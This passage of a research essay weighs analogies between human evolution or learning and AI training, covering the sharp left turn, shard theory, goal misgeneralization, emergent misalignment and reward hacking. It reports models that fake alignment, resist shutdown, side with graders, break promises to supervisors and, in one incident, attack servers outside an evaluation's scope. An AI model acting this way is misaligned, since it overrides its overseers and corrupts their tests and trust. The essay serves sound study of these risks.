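Suppose that 10% of a group of animals are friendly and the rest are hostile, that friendliness is fully inherited, and that 90% of friendly animals and 20% of hostile ones pass a test. After one round of selection, friendly animals make up

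0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) = 33%

of the breeding stock. If hostile animals learn to pass as often as friendly ones, the share stays at 10% however many rounds the breeder runs.

In his list of agreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts that a sufficiently capable AI could do well in training with a very wide range of motives, because doing well preserves its influence. Failing the test affects which foxes have pups but doesn't change a fox's mind, whereas training can change the model that gave the wrong answer. Unlike a fox, a model that wants to keep its present aims therefore has a reason to hide them.

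The breeder's best defence is to select for friendliness before the animals are clever enough to fake it. In the example above, five rounds with a working test would raise the share of friendly animals from 10% to 99.5%. If the test then stopped working, few hostile animals would be left to exploit it. Christiano's hypothetical programme has this advantage, because friendly humans run it throughout. He also thinks developers can study AIs that pretend to be more aligned than they are before such AIs become too powerful to control.

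This defence fails if the friendliness that the early tests measure turns into something else in a cleverer animal. One commenter on Christiano's post thought this was unlikely, because altruistic people often want to become more altruistic, and domineering people more domineering. By the same reasoning, people bred for friendliness would probably approve of it and try to strengthen it.

Soares expects the opposite, at least for AI. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that an AI reflecting on its motives may not keep the kindness it learned in training. It might notice that it is kind only to people it can see and settle the inconsistency by dropping kindness altogether. He compares this to someone who enjoys being snide about a rival group and eventually gives up the habit because of a slight doubt, even though the enjoyment was stronger.

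Both arguments generalise from how people reflect. Reflection sometimes strengthens a person's motive and sometimes removes it, so the human evidence doesn't show which is more likely in an AI.

Understanding the programme could also help. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that AIs will plausibly learn concepts such as helpfulness early, which makes their motives more likely to be organised around those concepts. But a system that understands what its trainers want is better able both to adopt that aim and to fake it, and breeding provides no evidence about which it will do.

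### Reward as a training signal

Breeding, like natural selection, changes genomes rather than the brains that learn, so Pope, Turner and Byrnes prefer to compare AI training to learning within a lifetime. In this comparison, the brain's reward system corresponds to the training signal, and an adult's values are the result of training.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains why the result need not be a desire for reward. People often speak as if an AI trained with reward must want reward, in the way that an employee wants wages. But in a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update after an action a is

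θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the model gave to that action. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward R determines the size of the step. A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

Turner therefore suggests thinking of a reward button as a "cognition-updater". If someone presses it whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time. That was probably something about rubbish and bins, and the robot may never have computed anything about the button.

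Now suppose the robot could press the button itself for a reward of 100, but at first has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying this at each step. There is a better than 90% chance that it never does so in 1,000 steps. In that case, no update includes the reward of 100, and the rewards for binning rubbish make the robot even less likely to press the button. Similarly, someone who has never taken heroin may know that it is intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason.

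If the robot did press the button, even by accident, the resulting update would be enormous. Turner is therefore arguing only that training doesn't automatically make a model pursue reward, which is compatible with some trained models doing so. Christiano accepts this limited claim. The claim resembles the weakest conclusion from human evolution, that training on X need not produce a desire for X, but it follows from how the algorithm works.

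### How people come to value things

In 2022 Pope and Turner proposed an account of human values called shard theory. They assume that genes leave most of the cortex roughly random at first, and that the cortex then learns by predicting its inputs and by reinforcement. Genes do specify some rewards, such as the one for tasting sugar.

Pope and Turner give the example of a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby happens to drink some, the sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever led to the drink, such as reaching for a pouch in plain view. As the child learns more about the world, the same tendency can draw on that knowledge and lead the child to look for juice in the kitchen. Pope and Turner call such a learned influence on decisions a shard. An adult has many shards, each active in particular situations, and they concern things like juice, friends and pets more than reward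 itself.

This would explain why so few people try to stimulate their reward circuits directly. Some neuroscientists could probably arrange the procedure for themselves, but they don't. They have learned to care mostly about things in the outside world, and they can foresee that the procedure would make them stop pursuing those things.

Human values also seem to survive some changes to the reward system. Blind people don't get the rewards that depend on sight, such as seeing a smile, but they don't seem to care any less about other people. If values were sensitive to every reward, losing so many should have a large effect. However, blind people still have the rest of a human brain and usually grow up among people who care for them. Some sighted people have very little empathy, so normal visual rewards aren't enough to produce it.

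*Niceness is unnatural* makes a related objection to expecting an AI to develop as a child does. Soares thinks people may imagine other minds using the same machinery they use to represent their own. If so, picturing someone else's pain could easily cause them pain. An AI might represent itself and other people in entirely different formats, and then the same rewards for kind behaviour would not produce empathy. He also points out that kindness is only one way of getting along with others. An agent could gain the same advantages from a reputation for honesty, or by making its thoughts easy for others to inspect.

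The comparison with childhood is reassuring only to the extent that AIs learn as children do. The values people acquire seem reasonable to us partly because we acquired ours in the same way, but cruelty and revenge are familiar too. According to the 2026 post on breeding, the brain often rewards people for bullying or cheating, and nobody can easily switch those rewards off. AI developers, like breeders, can choose what to reward, and could in principle reward better behaviour than most people manage.

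### The designer called Ev

Steven Byrnes doesn't find the evolution analogy useful, but he reaches a similar conclusion with a thought experiment about learning within a lifetime. It replaces evolution with an intelligent designer called Ev, who works on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants humans to have high inclusive genetic fitness.

Ev gives humans a powerful learning algorithm so they can learn to understand the world. Then she writes the reward function. She wants them to avoid injury, so she installs sensors for bodily damage and makes pain unpleasant. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue that triggers a reward, which depends on hunger. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the settings, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

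Byrnes thinks the results would surprise an imagined designer who had given humans their drives. Some people care intensely about walking under ladders or the position of Jupiter. Others dislike the drives they were given and take Ozempic to reduce their appetite. People have also invented ice cream and cola, and many satisfy the urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

In the analogy, Ev stands for the programmers, a human childhood for training, and adults for finished AIs. Leaving humans alone stands for letting AIs act and invent things without people following the details. Byrnes concludes that programmers should expect to be surprised by what an AI ends up caring about, even if they design its rewards carefully.

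Ev removes one of MacAskill's objections to the evolution analogy because, unlike evolution, she is trying to get a particular result. But her examples show two kinds of failure. Liking ice cream results from a fault in the reward function. Sweetness triggers the reward as Ev designed it, and the person learns to like what triggers it, but the reward doesn't match Ev's purpose. Taking Ozempic is closer to inner misalignment, because the reward system still favours eating but the person has learned to value health or appearance more and acts against it.

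Ev also gives up most of the control that developers have. She writes the rewards but doesn't choose what each child experiences, and she corrects nothing after she finishes testing. If she had come back when people first made sweets, she could have changed the sweetness detector. Developers can make such corrections as long as they can recognise a problem and the AI doesn't stop them. The thought experiment is therefore a better warning about an AI that people have stopped supervising than about training itself.

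| | Who sets the criterion | What changes | Whether correction is possible | What it suggests about learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nobody. It depends on which variants leave more copies in the conditions of the time | Genes, which then build brains that learn | Only through later selection, with no one checking for mistakes | A creature can understand what selection favoured and still want other things |
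| Selective breeding | The breeder, who also chooses much of the environment | Genes, through the choice of parents | Yes, between generations, if the breeder notices the fault and suitable variation exists | People can produce simple dispositions such as tameness, with side effects on traits they don't measure. No one has tested it on an animal that understands the programme |
| Learning within a lifetime | Genes set the basic rewards. Parents and others choose some of the experiences | Connections in one brain | Partly. Others can teach and discourage, but they can't easily rewrite the basic rewards | Adults mostly value things connected with reward, not reward itself. The values are familiar because people share a brain design and similar upbringings |

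## Whether values hold when abilities grow quickly

Writers on AI alignment also use human evolution to predict when AI values will fail. People went from the first farms to Moon landings in about 430 generations, and in that time their inherited drives became a much worse guide to fitness. Soares expects something similar to happen to AI, but faster.

### Soares's two claims

Soares predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI's abilities will at some point jump and that its alignment will not keep up. He calls this the sharp left turn.

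Soares expects some team to build an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology and threaten the world more or less alone. It wouldn't need training in its most dangerous skills, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He thinks this is because very different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. These lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about bags of apples rest on arithmetic. He compares learning them to sliding into a well. The AI wouldn't have to redesign itself to gain these abilities, since humans have far surpassed other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

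The second claim starts from the usefulness of accurate thinking for almost any goal. Soares sees no comparable force pulling an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want. He also thinks greater ability will break safeguards that used to work. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it, to avoid stripping the landscape of resources, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training succeeds, and the company concludes alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes able to plan far beyond the games. Its training against wishful thinking still holds, because wishful thinking spoils any plan. Its willingness to let people switch it off disappears, because most plans go better if the planner is still running.

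An AI's abilities could grow quickly without its values changing, and its values could drift even if its abilities grew slowly.

Human history supports the first claim better than the second. Soares points out that humans with machines suddenly outperformed other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. For the second, he relies on the fact that learning about genes didn't make people aim at fitness. But apes never aimed at fitness either, so no earlier alignment broke down. People still have the drives they inherited from apes, and new abilities, including contraception, changed what those drives led to.

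This matters for Soares's prediction about safeguards. People know that enjoying good meals is a poor guide to fitness, but as he says, they aren't tempted to rewire their brains to stop enjoying them. If an AI's willingness to accept shutdown were as deep as the human enjoyment of food, the human precedent suggests it would survive as the AI's abilities grew. Soares expects it to be shallow, and he may be right, but he bases this on the argument about planning rather than on human history.

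A commenter on his post asked why an AI wouldn't learn to think accurately long before it learned to pursue goals coherently, which includes avoiding shutdown. The two abilities needn't arrive together, even if they have the same underlying structure. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but the industrial revolution gave people vast amounts of energy without letting them create vast amounts of matter.

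The forecast is hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects AIs to do well on such tests before the turn. He says his mind could be changed by a technical understanding of intelligence, or by seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but he can't specify those thresholds beforehand. He admits it is inconvenient that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late.

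### Pope's explanation from culture

Pope argued in 2023 that human abilities jumped because culture let each generation start with part of what the previous one knew, and that AI training lacks this cause. Other animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes, so a species improves at the pace of selection however much its members learn.

Pope roughly estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, that is equivalent to more than 100,000 updates per generation.

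On this account, human brains had been learning quickly all along, with no sudden large improvement, but nearly all of what they learned was lost until culture preserved some of it. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result.

Pope concedes that developers train each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses so much more computation than the last that there is little to recover. If every model used four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only

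1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

as much as the newest.

To repeat the human jump in abilities for the same reasons, a developer would have to create a learner inside the training process with an objective that doesn't include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. Researchers have tried two-level training on a much smaller scale. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner-level computation.

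Pope makes a related argument about values, objecting to the way people who use the evolution analogy usually treat ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment. Each person's brain learns its values afresh in modern conditions, so ancestral and modern humans are products of separate training runs. In CoinRun, by contrast, the same agent trained on the original levels and then ignored the coin when it was moved.

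### Whether an event with a known cause is still evidence

Pope argued that if we understand why humans had a sharp left turn, and AI development lacks that cause, there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the causes are never exactly the same. He argued that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness, we would surely be less worried about AI. What actually happened should therefore make us more worried.

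Pope answered that such a world is close to impossible, because culture made the human jump almost certain. Let G be the hypothesis that something general about optimisation causes sharp left turns, in AI as well as in evolution. The human jump supports G only if it would have been less likely without G. If we start with even odds on G, and the jump was certain if G is true, the probability of G after seeing the jump is

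1 / (1 + q),

where q is the chance of the jump if G is false. With q at 1, the probability stays at 50%. It rises to 56% if q is 0.8, and to 83% if q is 0.2. The human jump is therefore weak evidence if Pope's account of culture is roughly correct, and much stronger evidence if the account is wrong.

Mowshowitz also did not find the point about separate training runs reassuring. If values depend so heavily on the conditions in which a mind learns, training more capable AIs in new ways on new data could change their values too.

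### What happened with culture

In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit disputed Pope's account of other animals. They pass on information in many ways besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, hormones affect them before birth, and young beavers inherit dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. Kulveit thinks these give animals a great deal of capacity for copying. If preserving what animals learn was so valuable, selection should have used these means long before humans existed.

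Pope's own figures strengthen this objection. They imply that a species that preserved only a millionth of its learning would gain 1,200 updates per generation from culture, compared with one from selection. Chimpanzees learn from one another how to crack nuts and fish for termites, so they probably preserve at least that much, but their technology hasn't taken off. A takeoff must therefore require more than passing on a little knowledge.

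A commenter replied to Kulveit that, without symbolic language, none of the channels animals use can carry much general knowledge about the world. The commenter thought the important step was reaching a critical point where more knowledge is passed on than is lost through death.

A simple model shows how such a point could work. Suppose each generation inherits a share s of its parents' knowledge, discovers one unit for itself, and makes further discoveries equal to 5% of what it inherited. If the parents had K units, their children have

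K′ = 1 + 1.05sK.

| Share of knowledge inherited | What happens over many generations |
|---|---|
| 50% | Knowledge levels off at about 2 units |
| 90% | It levels off at about 18 units |
| 95% | It levels off at 400 units |
| 96% | It never levels off, and eventually grows by about 0.8% per generation |
| 99% | It never levels off, and eventually grows by about 4% per generation |

In this model, a small improvement in how well parents pass on knowledge is enough to turn a species whose technology stands still into one whose technology grows forever. Pope could still be right that preserving knowledge caused the jump in human abilities, but the jump would then have depended on how reliably people preserved it. A gradual improvement in an AI's memory could have an equally abrupt effect.

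Kulveit offers another explanation, in which culture is a second evolutionary search. Ideas and practices spread from brain to brain, and the ones that spread best survive. This search found fire, symbolic communication and trade, which gave people large advantages. A small accident could have started it. Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Its inhabitants might be able to pass on far more than 128 bits long before anyone found the right ones.

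He doesn't claim to know that this happened, because some ten thousand generations of culture have changed human genes so much that modern people are a poor guide to the ancestors who started it. He is also sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution, including those about sudden jumps. He objects that Pope's rule applies only "if we understand the mechanism", which he says we don't.

The human jump was also slow in one respect. According to another commenter's timeline, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago with only a moderate advantage over other human species, and began farming about 12,000 years ago, independently in six places. If so, most of the growth in human power came long after the brain that made it possible had evolved. A close parallel in AI would be a model that people had used for a long time before its abilities grew quickly. Its developers would have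 had plenty of time to study it, but its good behaviour until then might have given them false confidence.

Finally, Kulveit questions whether AI training avoids the loss that Pope attributes to animals. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new conversation and checking whether it still knows it. A person would remember, but GPT-4 can use the explanation only during the first conversation because its parameters don't change.

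### Autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), centers on this missing ability, which he calls autonomous learning. A system that learns autonomously keeps getting better without anyone supplying the answers. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, did this within the rules of Go and chess by learning entirely from games against itself. Humanity has done it with science and technology. The process involves generating new ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones.

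The selection can rely on experiments or on what Byrnes calls discernment, the ability to tell whether ideas fit together and make sense. Mathematicians have made great progress with discernment alone. It keeps working in subjects nobody has explored, so an autonomous learner can learn far more than its designers taught it. But nothing in this process checks whether the learner still wants what its designers intended. Byrnes thinks abilities can generalise further than alignment in this sense, which is also why Ev's humans surprise her after she leaves them alone.

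Language models are different because they get most of their knowledge from text by people who have already generated, selected and accumulated ideas. That text also contains a great deal about human values. Models can also generate ideas and judge some of them, but accumulating them is harder, as the GPT-4 example shows. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers comes closer to autonomous learning, since the model improves through its own attempts. Even then, developers choose the problems and can stop to test the model. Autonomous learning is most likely to recreate the human problem when the AI runs the whole process itself, on subjects its developers can't follow, and keeps the results.

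Pope expects a lack of good ways to judge work to limit how much AI systems can teach themselves. A system can teach itself only where it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. Go is unusually easy to judge because the rules determine who won, but nobody has a quick, reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, 18% are wrong but convincing, and 72% are obviously wrong. A judge that rejects only the obvious mistakes accepts 28% of the answers, of which 10/28, or 36%, are right. If the model learns to give right and convincing wrong answers in the same proportions as the accepted answers, its accuracy rises from 10% to 36% in one round. After that, the judge accepts everything, so the model stops improving.

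In science, an experiment may eventually expose convincing mistakes. A model that only appears to share its developers' values is harder to expose, because the judges are people, or networks trained to predict what people will approve of. This difference gives some support to Soares's second claim without relying on evolution.

### The case that alignment generalises further

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued, contrary to Soares, that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. Most people can recognise a well-run hospital, for instance, but few could run one. People also write constantly about what they value, so a language model learns about human values while learning about everything else. Developers can often turn this knowledge into a reward model, a network that predicts which answers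 people prefer, by adding a small component to an existing language model. Learning to act effectively in a complicated world over long periods is much harder than learning what people value.

If Millidge is right, an AI in an unfamiliar situation will tend to know what people would want before it can do much there. That is safer than the reverse order, which Soares expects. But Millidge's argument is mainly about judgement, and a model could judge outcomes well without acting on its judgements. Developers would have to make the model act on them and ensure that it kept doing so as it learned more.

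Byrnes partly reconciles the two positions by pointing out that they assume different amounts of supervision. Millidge's argument applies best to an AI that people continue to supervise, in situations they understand well enough to judge. Soares's applies best to an AI that discovers things on its own and acts on them before anyone else understands them. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

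### AI systems that do AI research

Pope accepts that AI progress could accelerate suddenly in other ways, for example if AIs start doing AI research or gathering their own training data. He considers AIs gathering their own data riskier, because repeated training on an AI's own output could lead it away from human values. But he expects either process to be less abrupt than the jump in human abilities and to leave time for experiments.

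He also thinks alignment methods would mostly survive it. He listed eight methods and eleven recent advances in AI, and didn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods, apart from tools that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. Developers can test this by choosing one item from each list and measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective. The test is useful, but the advances he listed are the incremental kind that human researchers make. Soares is worried about much larger ones, and Mowshowitz doubted that tests on today's systems would reveal what happens to a far more capable AI.

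Companies that use AIs as researchers could make very fast progress without contradicting Pope's premise that no process inside an AI outpaces the training that shapes it, because a company's rate of progress doesn't show how much a model learns by itself. A more direct test would compare how much a model gains from its own learning after training with how much it gained from training.

When AIs drive the research, Pope's argument depends more on his assumption that there will be time for experiments. If AIs produce advances faster than people can check them, developers may not find out in time which alignment methods have stopped working.

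### When the human case would be informative

The human case would be more informative about an AI that kept learning after training ended. The AI would have to store what it learned, either in its parameters or in records that other AIs could use, and lose little enough that its knowledge kept growing, as in the last two rows of the table. Whatever determined which lessons it kept would have to favour success over the developers' intentions. The AI would also have to change faster than its developers could correct it, as human culture changed faster than selection could adjust human drives.

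A language model meets few of these conditions if it starts every task with the same parameters and its developers test it before each new version. AIs could meet all of them if they ran their own laboratories and trained their successors on the results, and people couldn't follow the work.

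## What experiments on trained models show

Researchers can train a neural network many times, changing one thing at a time, which they can't do with human evolution. Some critics of the evolution analogy think these experiments have made the analogy obsolete.

### Whether direct evidence replaces the analogy

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that even poor experiments on AI now tell us more than broad analogies do, though such analogies may have been part of the best available guess in 2005. It uses wars as an example. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for a guess about the next one. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine this way, because there is direct evidence about that war.

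Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering parables instead of such evidence. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. They point out that millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

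Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a model's friendly words show much, because its makers trained it until it said such things. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, they say, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

The comparison leaves out that people trust the colleague because we know a great deal about other people, and very few of them are poisoners. We have no similar record for AIs more capable than today's. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that bad behaviour can't support a theory that would have explained good behaviour equally well.

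S.K., who answered the essay point by point on LessWrong, replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world. A model with hostile aims would therefore gain nothing by acting on them now, so its good behaviour doesn't show how a model that could do those things would behave.

That is a good reply about catastrophe, but catastrophe is only the strongest of the argument's four conclusions. The three weaker ones are that training on X need not produce a desire for X, that this holds even for a learner that understands X, and that a mismatch is the likely default. Researchers can study all three in models that aren't capable of a takeover.

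### Proxies, graders and intentions

A model can learn to pursue a proxy, the reward itself, the approval of the grader (the process that assigns the reward), or roughly what its developers intended.

A hypothetical CoinRun agent that understands its own training illustrates the difference. The designers move the coin to the middle of the level, and the agent finds out that a bug now awards the points for touching the left wall.

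| What the agent learned to pursue | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| A proxy, the right-hand end of the level | The right-hand end |
| The score | The left-hand wall |
| The coin, as the designers intended | The middle |

Human evolution illustrates only how selection can produce values that are proxies for its criterion. It has no equivalent of the difference between satisfying a grader and doing what the grader's designers wanted, because there was no intention behind natural selection's criterion.

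### Agents that learned a place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, reports the original CoinRun result. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the misplaced coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even this small advantage may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

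Langosco's group found similar behaviour in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour came from the network and the learning method.

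The game closest to the human case involves keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The researchers compare keys to food in human evolution, because both are means to an end that the learner came to pursue for their own sake. They suggest that learners often pick up such proxies because the proxies occur more frequently than the real reward.

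The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that predicted its reward. The two parts learned different proxies, which makes it harder to say what goals these agents had learned. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall where the coin usually was, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials where it got that far.

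Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the results. In the replication that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze was harder to fix, and the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

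These experiments are strong evidence that training on X need not produce a desire for X. They can't show that mismatch is the likely default, because the researchers arranged for the proxy and the reward to coincide.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Language models can learn something much broader than their training data contains. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

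Training on bad advice can also cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code can. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, each trained on bad advice in one field (medicine, finance or sport). On 168 prompts outside those fields, between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned.

Part of the effect may come from fine-tuning in general. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this area, reports the same test on models that had learned only harmless preferences, some aesthetic and some scatological. Judges rated 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, close to the 4.0% another group found after training on deliberately bad code. Rates near 30% are too high to explain this way, but a rate of a few per cent means little unless researchers also test a model trained on harmless data.

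Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing good data with the bad data, an obvious remedy, can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it general questions. Fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when they asked the same questions and told the model to format its answers as code, 22% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Models given further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation also passed the standard test but failed when a prompt resembled code.

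In another experiment, one-fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

Ordinary testing can easily miss behaviour like this. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those. It then misbehaves in one conversation in 4,000, and the chance that 1,000 random test conversations all go well is

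(1 − 1/4,000)^1,000 ≈ 78%.

A service with a million conversations a day would still have about 250 bad ones.

The researchers deliberately trained the models to write insecure code, but the misconduct spread surprisingly far beyond that. One interpretation is that the models learned to play a generally bad assistant, who would write insecure code among other things. The results support the modest claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that training and the resulting preferences are related in a complicated way. They don't support the claim that a mismatch between the two is the default, since the researchers chose the bad data. The same tendency to generalise might also help developers, if a few examples of good conduct spread as widely.

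### Reward hacking and the wording of instructions

Developers can also reward bad conduct by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing code that passes the provided tests but fails on everything else. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards in training also became more likely to misbehave on unrelated prompts.

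The reward hacking comes from a fault in the training objective, so it is not inner misalignment. The other misconduct is closer to inner misalignment, because the reward never favoured that misconduct.

One countermeasure is to change the instructions but not the reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) rewrote the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour, for instance by requesting code that works only on the given tests. After training, the models were less likely to behave that way when the prompt didn't ask for it. Prompts that strongly elicited the behaviour before training worked better.

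The way gradient descent works may explain this. Suppose a model chooses a hack with probability p and an honest solution otherwise. Training on an example of the hack pushes the model towards hacking in proportion to 1 − p. With an ordinary prompt, p might be 0.01, so the push is proportional to 0.99. With a prompt that asks for a hack, p might be 0.9, so the push is proportional to only 0.1. The model already does what the example shows, so training probably changes its general behaviour little.

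Anthropic has used this method in training its own models, but it isn't a complete solution. Dubiński and colleagues found that the special instruction could come to trigger broader misconduct, and so could harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the models trained on answers they had written themselves. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that prepares the model at an earlier stage. In models then trained on risky advice, this method reduced misaligned answers on other subjects from 41% to 17%.

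Developers can change what a language model learns from an action by changing the request that comes before it. Selection has no equivalent of these instructions, since a breeder can't tell a hen when pecking other hens is acceptable. This is another reason not to infer the likely rate of mismatch in AI from the human case.

### Models that follow the grader

Developers try to reward what they want, so it is hard to tell whether a model is doing what they want or what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

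The researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style the grader rewards in its documents, its behaviour depends more on the grader than on the leadership. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't be imitating an example. The researchers put the conflict in the training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

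The researchers tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to the grader.

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained for ability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew on average as training went on. The control preferences, between users, leadership and European law, changed much less.

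Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model broke its promise.

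| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time in one condition and 9% in the other, so the odds differed by a factor of about 68. For the early version, the factor was about 2. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

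Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

The implication for the evolution analogy depends on what X is. If X is the reward, training on X did produce something like the pursuit of X. This is consistent with Turner's distinction between reward and goal, since he argued only that training on a reward doesn't automatically make a model pursue it. But it differs from what the human case would suggest, because people who learned what selection favours did not start pursuing it.

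If the developers wanted honesty, the late version of o3 is an example of mismatch. In some transcripts, the model's reasoning included a statement that the leadership wanted honesty, but the model still broke its promise. This is evidence that a learner can understand an aim without adopting it. It is better evidence than the human case because training was still shaping o3 as it became more sensitive to the grader, whereas humans learned about fitness long after selection had formed their motives.

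Moving the coin corrected the CoinRun agent because running to the right then lost points. Training on more varied tasks may not correct a model that works out what the grader rewards, because if the model is right about this, it loses no points on any new task.

The versions of o3 in these experiments had no safety training, so the results don't show how the model OpenAI released behaves. Most of the tests involved coding, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

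A recent incident may involve the same tendency. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This is an interpretation of a single incident, not the result of a controlled experiment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) adds that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and suggests that training which rewards rule-breaking could be one cause of such incidents.

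### Training a model to follow rules

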